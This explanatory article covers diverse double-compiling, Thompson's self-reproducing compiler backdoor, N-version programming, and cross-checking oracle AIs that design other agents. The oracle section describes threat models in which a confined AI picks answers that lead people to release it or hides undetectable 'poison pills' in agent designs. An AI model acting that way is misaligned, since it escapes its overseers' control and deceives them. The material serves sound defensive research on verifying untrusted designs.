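# Cross-checking independent designers: diverse double-compiling, N-version programming and AI-designed agents

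## Why one would compare the work of separate designers

Cross-checking separate designers means giving the same task to two or more designers who do not communicate, then comparing what they deliver. It is meant for cases where nobody can tell by inspection whether a single design is sound. Computing has two established forms. Diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler to check whether someone has tampered with the first. N-version programming runs several separately written programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs or takes a vote. Writers on AI safety have suggested a similar check for question-answering AI systems, which people could also ask to design other AI systems.

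People who did not design a system themselves may want to know whether it contains a *hidden flaw*, one that inspection and ordinary testing do not reveal. A programmer might download a compiler from a company she has no particular reason to trust, or an aircraft maker might receive a flight-control program from a contractor. A laboratory might ask an AI system for an *agent design*, meaning a specification, a program or a set of trained weights for another AI system that will act in the world.

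Programmers write *source code*, text in a language such as C that other programmers can read. A *compiler* translates it into an *executable*, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. Reviewers usually read the source and assume that the executable matches it. Reading the executable instead is hardly feasible for large programs. David A. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), calls repeated close review of industrial compilers' executables impractical. Trained weights, the numbers that training sets inside a neural network, have no source text that explains what they do. Also, no procedure can decide, for every pair of executables, whether the two always behave alike.

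### Oracles as designers

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and calls the oracle a regularly proposed route to AI that is safe for people. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system that can act in the world only by answering questions. It is usually pictured as a computer that controls no machinery and communicates with its users only by text.

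*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) argues that a safe oracle is strictly easier to build than a safe autonomous AI, because people would have to agree on less. If libertarians, communists and Kantians each built an autonomous AI that they considered safe, each group would have to give it most of their own values, and the resulting AIs would differ. But all of them would accept the same description of a safe oracle, which is that it stays confined and answers accurately. Armstrong also expects a sufficiently able AI to help develop better AI. People could therefore build an oracle first, keep it confined, and ask it how to build a safe autonomous AI.

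The laboratory takes the detour to get help with the hard part of the plan, which is making the successor safe. A team might well know how to build a powerful agent without knowing how to make it safe. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on oracles, notes that anyone able to make a good oracle can probably make a generally capable AI as well, but such a team could still need help making that AI safe.

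A more serious difficulty is that confinement restricts what the oracle can do directly but not what people build from its instructions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume perfect confinement and point out that the oracle can still affect the world through its answers. In their deliberately pessimistic model, the oracle chooses its output to maximise a reward, at least one possible output leads people to release it, and release brings the highest reward available, so the oracle picks that output. One of their remedies is to restrict the oracle to a short list of answers already thought safe, or to messages too short to be dangerous, but an agent design seems unlikely to fit either restriction.

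An oracle can be dangerous even without an explicit wish to escape. Yudkowsky argues in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that the goal of answering questions is enough to produce further goals, such as acquiring information and improving the system's own code. Armstrong warns of brilliant technology that contains undetectable "poison pills", which is one reason he considers asking several oracles the same question.

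Error alone can also spoil a design. If people train an oracle by rewarding answers they like, they cannot be sure how it has internalised the concepts they meant to teach, and having its code does not help if they cannot understand it. An oracle with a slightly wrong concept of "safe" could, without any deception, put that mistake into every agent it designs.

### Faults, failures and planted flaws

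Reliability engineers distinguish a *fault*, which is a defect in a program or design, from a *failure*, which is a wrong output that a fault causes on a particular input. These definitions are simplified from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues' *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). *Basic Concepts* also defines an "error" as the wrong internal state through which a fault leads to a failure.

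Suppose a flight-control program mishandles negative altitudes. The fault exists as soon as the programmer writes the line, but it causes no failure until the aircraft descends towards Amsterdam, whose airport lies about three metres below sea level. Until then the fault is *dormant*, and landings at higher airports don't reveal it. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most faults remaining in large, complex software are similarly elusive. They become active only under rare combinations of internal state and external requests, and testers struggle to reproduce them even after seeing them once.

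Faults also differ in origin. An accidental flaw is a mistake, while a *planted flaw* is a hidden flaw that the designer, or someone who has subverted the designer, put there on purpose, such as a Trojan horse, logic bomb or trapdoor. A deliberate trade-off that turns out badly, as when a developer drops a check to make the program faster, counts as accidental because nobody meant harm.

A planted flaw generally has a *trigger*, the input or condition that activates it. Wheeler describes how Timothy Lloyd planted six lines of code in the systems of his employer, Omega Engineering. The trigger was the date 31 July 1996, when the code erased the company's contracts and the software that ran its manufacturing tools, causing an estimated $12 million in damage. Someone testing the systems a week earlier would have seen nothing wrong.

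Reading the code may not reveal whether a flaw is accidental or deliberate. In 2003 an unknown attacker tried to slip two lines into the Linux kernel that used a single equals sign, which assigns a value in C, where a reader would expect the double one that compares two values. Honest programmers often confuse the two. The developers caught the attempt because their change-tracking tools flagged a discrepancy, and a closer look then made the purpose clear. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, distinguished a bug from a Trojan horse by intent alone. He would call a compiler's mistranslation of a certain pattern a Trojan horse only if someone had caused it deliberately.

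Whether a flaw is deliberate matters to a defender, because an accidental mistake isn't designed to get past the checks. Wheeler points out that someone planting a flaw can run the defender's own analysis tools on it and keep revising it until the tools report nothing.

### Two kinds of comparison

A second designer gives the defender something to compare with, and there are two quite different things to compare.

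One option is to compare the artefacts themselves and test whether they are identical. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives a small example with a single compiler. One compiles a file, sets the result aside, compiles the same file again with the same settings, and has the computer compare the two results byte by byte. If the compiler is deterministic, meaning that the same input always yields the same output, the two results must match exactly, and even one differing bit needs an explanation. The comparison is quick and requires no understanding of what the files contain.

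Testing for exact identity is useful only when there is a reason to expect it, and with two designers there usually is none. Thompson recalls that he and his collaborator Dennis Ritchie once each wrote the same 20-line program. When he compared the two texts, he was astounded to find that they matched character for character. Such a match is plausible for a short program by two people who had worked together for ten years, but a match across a whole compiler would raise the suspicion that someone had copied.

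The other way to compare two designs is to run both on the same input and check whether they behave the same. Wheeler's example is a few lines of C that print the result of 2+2. Two sound compilers will almost certainly turn those lines into different executables, possibly for different types of processor, but both executables will print 4 when run. This test still works if the executables differ in every byte.

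When two separately designed programs agree on one input, that shows nothing about the next, and even many agreements show little about an input that somebody chose because nobody would try it. Developers find accidental compiler faults by generating random programs, compiling each with two compilers and comparing how the compiled programs behave. Wheeler thinks this method is extremely unlikely to expose a maliciously altered compiler. A million random trials will almost certainly reveal a fault that causes a failure on 1 random input in 1,000. But if the fault is triggered only by one particular string of eight letters and digits, a million random guesses have roughly 1 chance in 218 million of including it, because there are 62⁸, or about 218 trillion, such strings.

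A second weakness of behavioural comparison is that it misses an error when both designs give the same wrong output, however many tests are run. Its value therefore depends on how often this happens.

### Separate development and statistical independence

The word "independent" covers two ideas here, and confusing them has led people to claim too much for this kind of check.

Two programs are *separately developed* when their developers did not communicate. Their failures are *statistically independent* when the chance of both failing together equals the product of their separate chances of failing. A project manager can arrange separate development by putting the teams in different buildings, but cannot mandate statistical independence, because it is a property of the results rather than the process.

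Take two programs, A and B, written separately from the same specification. (Each such program is a *version*.) Each fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, then

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

At one input per second, each program fails about every 17 minutes, and both fail together about once every eleven and a half days, so adding a second version seems well worth the effort.

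The formula that holds whether or not the failures are independent is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

If program B fails on every input that defeats program A, both fail on 1 input in 1,000, as often as A alone. If their wrong outputs are also the same, the second version catches no errors. If B fails on a tenth of the inputs that defeat A, both fail on 1 input in 10,000, which is a tenth as often as one program alone but a hundred times as often as independence would predict. If the two programs fail on entirely different inputs, they never fail together, which is better than independence.

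An input on which both versions fail is a *coincident failure*, whether or not their wrong outputs are the same. Comparing the outputs detects the failure only if they differ. For example, if the correct answer is 8 and A returns 7 while B returns 9, the comparison reveals an error but not which outputs are wrong. If both return 7, the comparison does not detect the error.

Programs written by developers who never meet can still fail on the same input, because the developers work from one specification. If a passage in it is wrong, they may all implement the error, and if a passage is difficult, they may all make mistakes in implementing it. Avižienis and colleagues call faults with a common cause "related faults", and warn that even faults with different causes sometimes produce similar errors. Early calculations for N-version programming nevertheless assumed that versions fail independently.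 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment in the 1980s and found that it did not hold.

These probabilities do not apply to planted flaws. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 describes inputs as they normally arrive, whereas an attacker picks the input. Planted flaws are also less likely than honest mistakes to coincide by chance, which helps the defender. Two strangers can easily misread the same sentence of a specification, but they are very unlikely to choose the same secret password by accident. For two designs to share a planted flaw, someone must have reached both designers, or the designers must have found a way to coordinate.

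### How a compiler compiles itself

Compilers are programs, so they too have to be compiled. They are often written in the language they compile. Unix's C compiler, for example, was written in C.

Developers must write the first C compiler in another language. After that, they can compile the source code of each new version with the executable of the previous one. They often then compile the same source again with the new executable, so that the compiler they release benefits from its own latest improvements in speed.

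Thompson gives the example of a small change to a C compiler. Inside a piece of text, C uses a backslash and a letter for characters that do not print, such as `\n` for a new line. Suppose the developers want to add `\v` for the vertical tab. The tidy way is to write a rule in the compiler's source that itself uses `\v`, but the existing executable has no rule for `\v` and rejects the source. So they write the character's code number, 11, into the source instead, compile it, and install the result as the official compiler. Because the new executable accepts `\v`, they can now replace the 11 in the source with `\v` and compile it successfully.

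From then on, the number 11 appears nowhere in that rule's source code. It remains in the executable, and each generation of the compiler passes it to the next. Thompson went on to demonstrate that a planted flaw can be passed on in the same way.

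## The compiler attack and the steps of diverse double-compiling

The idea was ten years old when Thompson lectured on it. In 1974 the US Air Force published a security evaluation of Multics, a time-sharing operating system designed for security from the start. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, recall that they searched Multics for weaknesses and then planted *trap doors*, hidden pieces of code that let an intruder past the system's controls, to see whether the manufacturer, Honeywell, would find them before shipping the software. Honeywell delivered one of them to the Air Force's computer at the Pentagon. The evaluators had disarmed it, so it could do no harm unless someone changed one instruction, and their report hinted at it. Nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

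These trap doors were changes to executables, so a customer could remove them by recompiling the system from source. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source for that purpose. But customers would compile Multics with a PL/I compiler that was itself written in PL/I. The evaluators saw that a trap door in this compiler could insert others into the operating system whenever somebody compiled the system, and could reinsert itself whenever the compiler compiled its own source.

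Thompson built the attack that Karger and Schell had only described. He had read about the idea in an Air Force document that he could no longer identify, and he asked his lecture audience for the reference. Karger and Schell later gave him a copy. People now call it the "trusting trust" attack, after the title of the lecture.

### How the flaw survives in clean source

Thompson targeted `login`, the Unix program that checks users' passwords. He altered the C compiler to compare the code it was compiling with a pattern taken from the source of `login`. When it found a match, the compiler compiled different code instead. The resulting `login` accepted either the user's own password or one that Thompson knew, so he could log in as any user.

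Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this. He therefore added a second alteration, triggered by a pattern in the compiler's own source. When the altered compiler found this pattern while compiling a new compiler, it inserted both alterations into the new one.

To insert itself, a piece of code has to contain its own text. Thompson's example program does this by storing most of its text as a list of numbers. It prints the list twice, once as numbers and once as the text they encode, so the output is the program's own source. Such a program can contain any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest. In the compiler, the extra material was the attack on `login`.

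Thompson put both alterations into the compiler's source, compiled it with the ordinary compiler, and installed the result as the official compiler. Then he deleted the alterations from the source. The source was now clean, but whenever anyone compiled it, the installed executable put both alterations into the new compiler. They survived in the same way as the code number for the vertical tab.

Let c(s, X) stand for the executable that compiler X produces from source s. If A is the subverted compiler and s_A its clean source, then c(s_A, A) is also subverted. So is the compiler that c(s_A, A) produces from s_A, and so on for as long as the triggers keep matching.

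Reading s_A does not reveal the attack because s_A contains no malicious code. Recompiling catches a simpler attack, in which somebody replaces a single program's executable with a harmful one, because the newly compiled file differs from the harmful one. In this attack, however, recompiling produces the same subverted file. Many compiler developers also run a *bootstrap test*, in which they compile their compiler's source with some other compiler, compile it again with the result, compile it a third time with that second result, and check that the last two executables are identical. The test finds many accidental mistakes, but *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* points out that a subverted compiler can pass it.

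The remaining option is to inspect the executable, which is laborious even without interference. According to Wheeler's dissertation, Thompson also subverted the disassembler, the program that displays machine instructions in readable form, to hide the changes. He used the attack successfully on another group at Bell Labs, his employer, and later gave assurances that the compiler never left the company. In the lecture, Thompson said he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler or a loader, or even the processor's microcode.

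Wheeler thinks that routine changes to the compiler's source protect against the attack less than they seem to. Such changes will eventually stop a trigger from matching the source, but an attacker can plant many narrow triggers in different parts of the compiler, so that some survive each change. If one misfires, the programmers may mistake this for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it.

### The procedure

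In 1984 a writer named Draper proposed countering the attack by compiling the source with a different compiler and then compiling it a second time to obtain a clean compiler. This and similar proposals gave the defender a new compiler but did not show whether the old one was compromised, and they left the defender relying entirely on whichever compiler had produced the replacement. Wheeler notes that none of the papers recognised that the result could be identical, bit for bit, to the original executable. Henry Spencer posted the first version of the complete idea online in 1998, in a few sentences. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling and developed it, first in a 2005 conference paper and then in his dissertation.

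The procedure involves these items:

- A, the executable of the compiler under test, and s_A, the source from which its supplier claims to have made it
- P, the compiler that supposedly produced A (its *parent*), and s_P, the source of P
- T, the *trusted compiler*, which the defender chooses.

The supplier claims that A = c(s_A, P). P need not be very different from A, and is often the previous version or the same version with other settings.

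Before starting, the defender should test the supplier's claim by compiling s_A with P under the original conditions and confirming that the result is A. Wheeler compares this *regeneration check* to the control in an experiment. If it fails, some relevant setting or file is missing or uncontrolled, and a later mismatch would be weak evidence of subversion. He found that the check often fails because many organisations don't record everything needed to reproduce their own executables. A subverted compiler can still pass, since a subverted P will insert the same alterations again.

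Then come the two compilations that give the method its name, and the comparison:

1. Compile s_P with T. The result is stage 1 = c(s_P, T).
2. Compile s_A with stage 1. The result is stage 2 = c(s_A, stage 1).
3. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

The comparison covers the files' contents and any attributes that affect how they run, such as whether a file is executable. The date each file was written normally doesn't matter.

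To trust T, the defender only needs good reason to believe that it translates s_P correctly and contains no planted flaw that would affect this check. T may be slow, and it may contain bugs that s_P does not trigger or even planted flaws aimed at other programs. It has to compile only this one source correctly, whereas a compiler in general use has to handle every program its users write.

In 2005 Wheeler covered only the simpler case in which s_P and s_A are identical. This case is common because developers often recompile a new compiler with itself before releasing it. The steps become stage 1 = c(s_A, T) and stage 2 = c(s_A, stage 1), and the defender has one source to read instead of two. A shorter regeneration check tests whether A reproduces itself, so that c(s_A, A) = A.

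The general form covers compilers whose parent compiler has different source code. It also covers two compilers that were each built with the other, such as a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java.

### A clean compiler

The procedure compares the output of P with the output of stage 1, which is a second executable made from P's own source. It never compares the output of T with the output of P, so it doesn't matter that two different compilers will never produce identical files. People often object that this difference defeats the procedure, and Wheeler lists the objection among the misconceptions he has found hardest to correct.

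Suppose A is version 5 of a compiler for an older PC processor, and P is version 4. The source s_P has a rule that the compiler should write the one-byte instruction 40 (in hexadecimal) when a program adds one to a number in a certain register. T has no such rule and always writes the general instruction for addition, which takes the three bytes 83 C0 01. Both s_P and s_A contain a counter that goes up by one.

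The supplier compiled s_A with P. P applied the rule to the counter in s_A, so A contains the byte 40 at that point.

The defender compiles s_P with T to produce stage 1. T has no rule for the short form, so it translates the counter in s_P as 83 C0 01. Stage 1 may therefore differ from P here, and probably in thousands of other places. But s_P contains the rule for the short form, and T translates that rule too, so stage 1 applies the rule when it runs.

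The defender now compiles s_A with stage 1. When stage 1 reaches the counter in s_A, it applies the rule and writes 40. It also translates every other line of s_A as P did, because s_P determines the output of both compilers. Stage 2 is therefore identical to A.

This is also why one compilation isn't enough. If the defender compiled s_A only once, with T, the result would contain 83 C0 01 where A contains 40, and many similar differences, even if nobody had tampered with anything. With a second compilation, T's choices of instruction appear only in the stage 1 compiler, where they affect its speed but not its output.

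T can produce code for a different type of processor. Stage 1 then runs on that processor but still writes code for the machine A runs on. Wheeler considers this an improvement, since a flaw that works on one type of processor is unlikely to work on the other.

### A subverted compiler

Suppose somebody subverted P several versions ago, the way Thompson described. The sources s_P and s_A are both clean, and the supplier suspects nothing. When the supplier compiles s_A, P finds the pattern it was altered to match and inserts both alterations, so A contains machine code that corresponds to nothing in s_A.

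The regeneration check succeeds because P inserts the same code again. The defender then compiles s_P with T. T contains no trigger for this source and translates it as written, so stage 1 is a working version 4 without the alterations. Stage 1 also compiles s_A as written, so stage 2 lacks the code that P inserted into A, and the comparison fails.

To pass the check, an attacker could leave the alterations in the source, where a reader might find them. Otherwise the attacker would have to subvert T or the machine that runs the compilations, so that stage 2 contains exactly the same alterations, or subvert the program that compares the files. The defender can choose T after the attacker has acted and can repeat the procedure with other compilers, in which case the attacker must have subverted every one.

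Having P insert the alterations only some of the time, at random, doesn't help the attacker either. The defender is checking one particular file, A, which either contains the extra code or does not.

T can be good enough to check A but unsuitable as a replacement for it. It may be too slow for daily work, run on the wrong processor, or support only the parts of the language that s_P needs. A small, plain compiler is easier to verify and so makes a better T. Even if T were fast and complete, people who switched to it would still depend on a single executable that nobody had checked. If they use T to check A instead, an attacker has to defeat both. An outside group can also run the check after release, and its result applies to everyone who uses the same file, including people who never receive the source.

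### What the proofs establish

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* turns the informal argument into three proofs in first-order logic. The theorem prover Prover9 found the proofs, and another program, Ivy, verified them. Wheeler used a third program, Mace4, to confirm that each set of premises is free of contradictions, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. The proofs show that the conclusions follow from the premises, but the defender has to establish that the premises hold for each particular compiler.

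The main proof concerns a match. Its conclusion is that if stage 2 equals A, then A *exactly corresponds* to s_A. This means that A does what s_A prescribes and nothing more, less or different. There are five premises:

- T accurately translates s_P.
- s_P describes a compiler that, once accurately compiled, accurately translates s_A.
- If a compiler accurately translates a source, the resulting executable exactly corresponds to that source.
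- Stage 1 is the result of compiling s_P with T.
- Stage 2 is the result of compiling s_A with stage 1.

T accurately translates s_P, so stage 1 is an accurate compilation of s_P. By the premise about s_P, stage 1 accurately translates s_A, so stage 2 exactly corresponds to s_A. If A is bit-for-bit identical to stage 2, A also exactly corresponds to s_A.

None of these premises involves P, the supplier, or how A was made, so a defender who gets a match can rely on it even if the supplier lied about A's history. In practice, the defender must also be sure that the comparison program is sound and that the two files are stage 2 and the A that people use.

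This result would be worthless if honest compilers never matched, so Wheeler also proves that under normal conditions they always do. That proof has nine premises. Five of them are definitions, and these four carry the weight:

- T accurately translates s_P.
- P exactly corresponds to s_P.
- The supplier really did produce A by compiling s_A with P.
- The compiler that s_P describes is deterministic when it compiles s_A, and also portable, meaning that its output is the same on every machine involved in the check or in A's original production.

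Stage 1 exactly corresponds to s_P because T accurately translates s_P. P also exactly corresponds to s_P. Stage 1 and P are therefore two executables of the same deterministic and portable program, so they produce the same output when given s_A. Stage 1's output is stage 2, and P's output is A.

Portability is needed because languages don't fully specify how programs behave. Wheeler gives the example of a C program that reads a whole number and adds one. Compiled with any two correct compilers, it will turn 5 into 6. But given 2,147,483,648, the two executables may print different results even if both compilers are correct, because the C standard guarantees only a much smaller range for that type of number. The premise is still fairly modest, because s_P has to behave predictably only on the input s_A. T does not have to be deterministic.

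The proof that honest compilers match does not require s_P to translate s_A correctly. If a bug in s_P mistranslates part of s_A, P and stage 1 make the same mistake, so the files still match. But the main proof does require correct translation, so with such a bug, a match no longer guarantees that A corresponds to s_A.

The remaining proof makes it easier to check one of these premises, that P exactly corresponds to s_P. The supplier usually made P by compiling s_P with an even earlier compiler, the grandparent G. If G translated s_P accurately, the premise holds, so a defender who has good evidence about G needs no separate evidence about P. Occasionally there is no G, for example because somebody translated s_P into machine code by hand, and then the defender has to justify the premise in some other way.

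### Reading a match

A match shows that A does what s_A prescribes, but not that what s_A prescribes is harmless. If a developer wrote the attack on `login` openly into s_A, stage 1 would translate it along with everything else, stage 2 would contain it, and the files would still match. Wheeler mentions a real compiler with unwelcome behaviour of this general kind. In 2016 users discovered that an update of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly inserting calls into the programs it compiled to report data about their use. Diverse double-compiling would typically not detect such insertions.

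Someone still has to read the source. Programmers do this routinely, but before the check they had no assurance that the source described the program they were running.

Reviewers have to read s_P as well as s_A. Suppose s_A is clean, but s_P contains an instruction to insert a trap door whenever it compiles s_A. P then inserts the trap door into A. Stage 1, an accurate compilation of the same s_P, inserts the same trap door into stage 2. Stage 2 therefore matches A, and someone who read only s_A would see nothing wrong. The proof still holds, because one of its premises is that s_P accurately translates s_A, and this s_P does not. When s_P is an earlier version of s_A, reviewers can read one of them in full and then only the differences.

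### Reading a mismatch

If stage 2 and A differ, at least one of the nine premises behind the proof that honest compilers match must be false, but the proof does not identify which one. P may contain a planted flaw, or somebody may have replaced A after the supplier compiled it. But a mismatch can also occur because T mistranslated part of s_P, or because the output of s_P depends on something that varies between runs, such as a random number. In Wheeler's first trial on a real compiler, ordinary programming errors caused the mismatch.

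The regeneration check helps narrow down the cause of a mismatch. If compiling s_A with P reproduces A, the supplier's account of that step is right. The remaining possible causes are that P does not correspond to s_P, that T mistranslated s_P, or that s_P behaves differently on different machines. Using a different T can help separate these, since two unrelated compilers are unlikely to mistranslate s_P in the same way.

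Even if a mismatch persists, A may still do exactly what its source, s_A, prescribes. The supplier might have caused the mismatch by appending unused data to the end of the file, inserting instructions that do nothing, or compiling s_A with some other sound compiler and naming the wrong parent.

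## What double-compiling needs in order to work, and its trials

Wheeler tried the procedure on four compilers: a small C compiler, two Lisp compilers, and GCC, the standard C compiler on Linux systems. It detected a flaw planted in one of the Lisp compilers. As far as anyone knows, neither C compiler had been tampered with, but neither matched at first, and Wheeler spent a long time finding out why.

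### The Tiny C Compiler

Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) reports the first trial, on the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), a small compiler that can compile itself. Wheeler compiled version 0.9.20 with GCC, worked up from there to version 0.9.22, and used the resulting executable as A. GCC was also the trusted compiler, T. The regeneration check succeeded, but stage 2 did not match A.

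One cause was a bug in tcc. The processor's instructions can store a small number in one byte instead of four, and tcc uses the short form where it can. To test whether a number fits, tcc cuts it down to its lowest byte, expands that byte back to four bytes, and compares the result with the original. For −36 the lowest byte is DC in hexadecimal, which should expand to FFFFFFDC, the original number. But tcc mistranslated the line of its own source that performs this test. A copy of tcc compiled by tcc expanded DC to 000000DC, so the test failed and the copy wrote the long form. GCC translated the line correctly, so stage 1 wrote the short form. As a result, at one point in tcc's support library, A had six-byte instructions where stage 2 had three-byte ones that did the same thing. Wheeler traced all this before he discovered that the bug was on tcc's to-do list.

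The other cause was two bytes that tcc never set. It stored one type of fractional number in 12 bytes but used only 10 of them. A zero in tcc's source came out as 12 zero bytes when tcc had compiled itself, and as 11 zero bytes followed by C9 when GCC had compiled tcc. The extra bytes don't affect how programs run, but they show up as a difference in a bit-for-bit comparison.

Wheeler rewrote both source lines to avoid the problems, and the files then matched exactly. He also covered the original version by inspecting the few lines that differed and compiling once more.

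### A subverted Lisp compiler

For a test with a planted flaw, Wheeler used two Lisp compilers written by Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one subverted. The subverted compiler misbehaves on two inputs. It replaces a toy login program with a different one, and it compiles the correct compiler's source into another copy of itself. Both compilers passed the bootstrap test and gave the same output on an ordinary program that calculates factorials.

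Wheeler adapted the compilers to Common Lisp and used an existing Lisp system, GNU CLISP, as T. Stage 2 was identical to the correct executable and different from the subverted one. The correct executable is about 60 lines long when printed, and the subverted one about 330, mostly copies of source code that it needs to recognise its targets and reproduce itself. A reader comparing the two could see that the subverted compiler checked for a login program, which a legitimate compiler has no reason to do.

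This was an easy case because Goerigk's compiler compares its input with a complete stored copy of the source it is looking for, so changing a single word of that source would disable the trigger. A better attack could be much smaller. Double-compiling would still produce a mismatch, but a defender who had just spent weeks on harmless mismatches might mistake a few differing bytes for another one.

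### GCC

The third trial, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, was meant to show that the method works on a large production compiler. Wheeler compiled the source of GCC 3.0.4 with the newer GCC that came with Fedora 9 Linux, then compiled the same source again with the resulting compiler to produce A. He chose version 11.0 of Intel's C compiler as T.

Stage 2 again did not match A. GCC's build script had skipped recompiling one library, libiberty, because the compiled copy was newer than its source, although according to GCC's documentation each round of the build would recompile the whole compiler. The finished compiler therefore contained a library compiled by whichever compiler had started the process, which was Fedora's GCC for A and Intel's compiler for stage 2. After Wheeler changed the build process to recompile the library, all seven files that make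 up the C compiler matched. They total 7,854,741 bytes, about 6.2 million of which are in the main program.

Wheeler trusted the assembler, the linker and the operating system without checking them. He had built A himself for the experiment, so the trial did not check any copy of GCC that other people were using.

### Keeping honest compilers identical

The check assumes that the parent compiler's output is deterministic. Random numbers or the timing of parallel tasks can make the output vary. Some Java compilers order part of their output by memory addresses, which many operating systems now randomize to hinder attackers. The stray bytes in tcc's output were another example of nondeterminism.

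A more common problem is that compiled files can record when they were made. The format tcc uses for its library does this, so two copies compiled a minute apart differ. Wheeler avoided this by comparing the files from the previous step, which contain no dates. If a compiler uses random numbers, the user can often fix the starting value, or *seed*, to get the same sequence every time.

When double-compiling produces a difference that looks harmless, it is safer to remove the cause and compare again than to ignore it. Wheeler thinks it possible, but extremely difficult, to show that a difference cannot matter when an adversary may have put it there. He would ignore dates and certain extra files for a different problem, deciding whether to install a package whose developer doesn't offer exact rebuilds, but there he assumes that the published source is benign and sensibly written.

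Exact comparison can also catch an attacker's mistakes. Thompson's subverted compiler had a bug that made it one byte longer each time someone recompiled it, and the group he had targeted eventually noticed the growth. A regeneration check would have found the extra byte without a second compiler.

Double-compiling also needs a second compiler that can compile the parent's source. Intel's compiler rejected GCC versions 3.4.4, 4.0.4 and 4.1.2, so Wheeler used 3.0.4 instead. Even Fedora's own GCC could not compile GCC 3.1.1. A mistranslation like tcc's is more confusing than a rejection, because the resulting mismatch looks like tampering.

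If no suitable compiler exists, the defender can extend one, rewrite the awkward parts of the source before compiling, or write a new compiler that handles only this program. Any tool that rewrites the source counts as part of T and needs the same trust. Compiler developers can make this easier by using only standard language features in their own source.

The defender also needs to know exactly how the supplier built A. Before the GCC trial, Wheeler's colleague Aaron Hatcher tried to reproduce the copies of GCC that Fedora distributed. He failed, even with help from a Red Hat engineer, because Fedora had not recorded everything that went into them. A Linux distribution compiles its packages over a long period while the compiler is changing, so a compiler's true parent may be an intermediate version that was never released.

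Details of the build environment can also affect the result. GCC's build process writes the full name of the working folder into the executable, so building the same source in different folders produces different files. Many Linux systems also keep a cache of earlier compilations to save time. The cache may supply a file that the wrong compiler produced, which could even make a subverted compiler appear to match. Wheeler removed the cache before he began.

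### How different the trusted compiler must be

The defender can rarely prove that T is free of flaws that affect this check, but can make them unlikely by choosing a T that has little in common with A and P. Wheeler suggests several ways to do this.

One way to make the second compiler independent is to use one from another vendor, with no shared source code. This rules out a flaw that both compilers inherited from the same code. Wheeler gives two reasons for thinking Intel's compiler is separate from GCC. Intel would have risked a serious copyright case by copying much of GCC's code into a proprietary product, and an attacker would have had to subvert two unrelated organisations.

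Another option is to choose a T much older than A and P. Its authors could hardly have planted a trigger for source that nobody had written yet, though an attacker who knows an old trigger and can shape the new source could make it fit. A newer T gives less assurance, because its authors could have studied A.

The defender must also be sure that the old compiler is old and that nobody has altered it since. paulj (2024), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, considers reliance on very old software a threat in itself. People use a file's *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, to confirm that the file is unaltered, but hashing methods become breakable with age. Wheeler recommends using several kinds of hash and comparing copies that different people have kept.

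An older version of A is a poor choice for T, since both may descend from the same subverted compiler. Wheeler also warns of a *pop-up attack*, in which the attacker adds malicious code to the source of version 2 and deletes it from the source of version 3. If the developers compile version 3 with version 2, the flaw survives in the executable, and someone who reads only the first and third sources sees nothing wrong. Wheeler recommends running the check on every release or, failing that, at unpredictable intervals.

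Running the check on different hardware and a different operating system rules out both flaws in the original operating system or its libraries and machine code that works on only one type of processor. An emulator, a program that imitates another machine, gives part of this benefit. Wheeler would also keep the machine off the network and run nothing else on it.

The defender can also change the source before T compiles it by renaming variables, reordering statements where the order doesn't matter, or translating the program into another language. This defeats triggers that depend on particular text.

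Accidental errors are a smaller worry. Two honest compilers could mistranslate the same line of the parent's source in the same way, and the files would match when they should not. Wheeler expects this to be rare in mature compilers, which have usually passed large test suites that include compiling themselves. Even if it happened, it would not hide an attack like Thompson's, which takes clever and deliberate programming.

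### Whether trust has only moved

A natural objection is that the defender has just moved their trust from A to T. paulj thinks that even rebuilding a whole system from a tiny starting program supports Thompson's point rather than answering it, and adds that most people lack the skill or time to do so.

Wheeler replies that T checks A and does not replace it, so the defender only has to trust that the attacker has not subverted both in compatible ways, a weaker assumption than trusting either one alone. If T contains a different flaw that affects the result, the files differ, which warns the defender.

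The defender can choose T after the attack, so an attacker facing ten candidates has to subvert all ten and make each one recognise the source of the other nine as well as its own. The defender can even write a compiler and keep it secret. Wheeler argues that this reverses the usual situation in security, where the defender has to protect every component and the attacker needs only one weak point.

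The check still requires some trust, because the operating system on which A normally runs could give the comparison program a clean file and run a different one. Wheeler proposes shutting that machine down and reading its disk from another machine. He compares a successful check to proof in a court of law, since confidence in T usually rests on evidence and judgement.

His argument about numbers is weaker if the compilers have a common ancestor. Suppose somebody subverted an early version of GCC so that it inserts a self-copying alteration into every compiler it recognises. P descends from that GCC, so P and A contain the alteration. T's developers wrote all their own source, but they compiled their first version with the same GCC, which recognised T and inserted the alteration there too. When T compiles the parent's source, it puts the alteration into stage 1, which then puts it into stage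 2. The files match, although the attacker broke into only one project.

For this reason Wheeler would prefer a T that no version of A or P has ever compiled. He also thinks the attack would be hard, since developers usually first compile a new compiler very early, when an attacker may not know it exists. That gives some protection, but it depends on the attacker's ignorance, which the defender can't infer from the fact that two compilers come from different vendors. In a reader discussion on LWN, one participant also insists that the comparison is conclusive only if the two starting compilers are independent.

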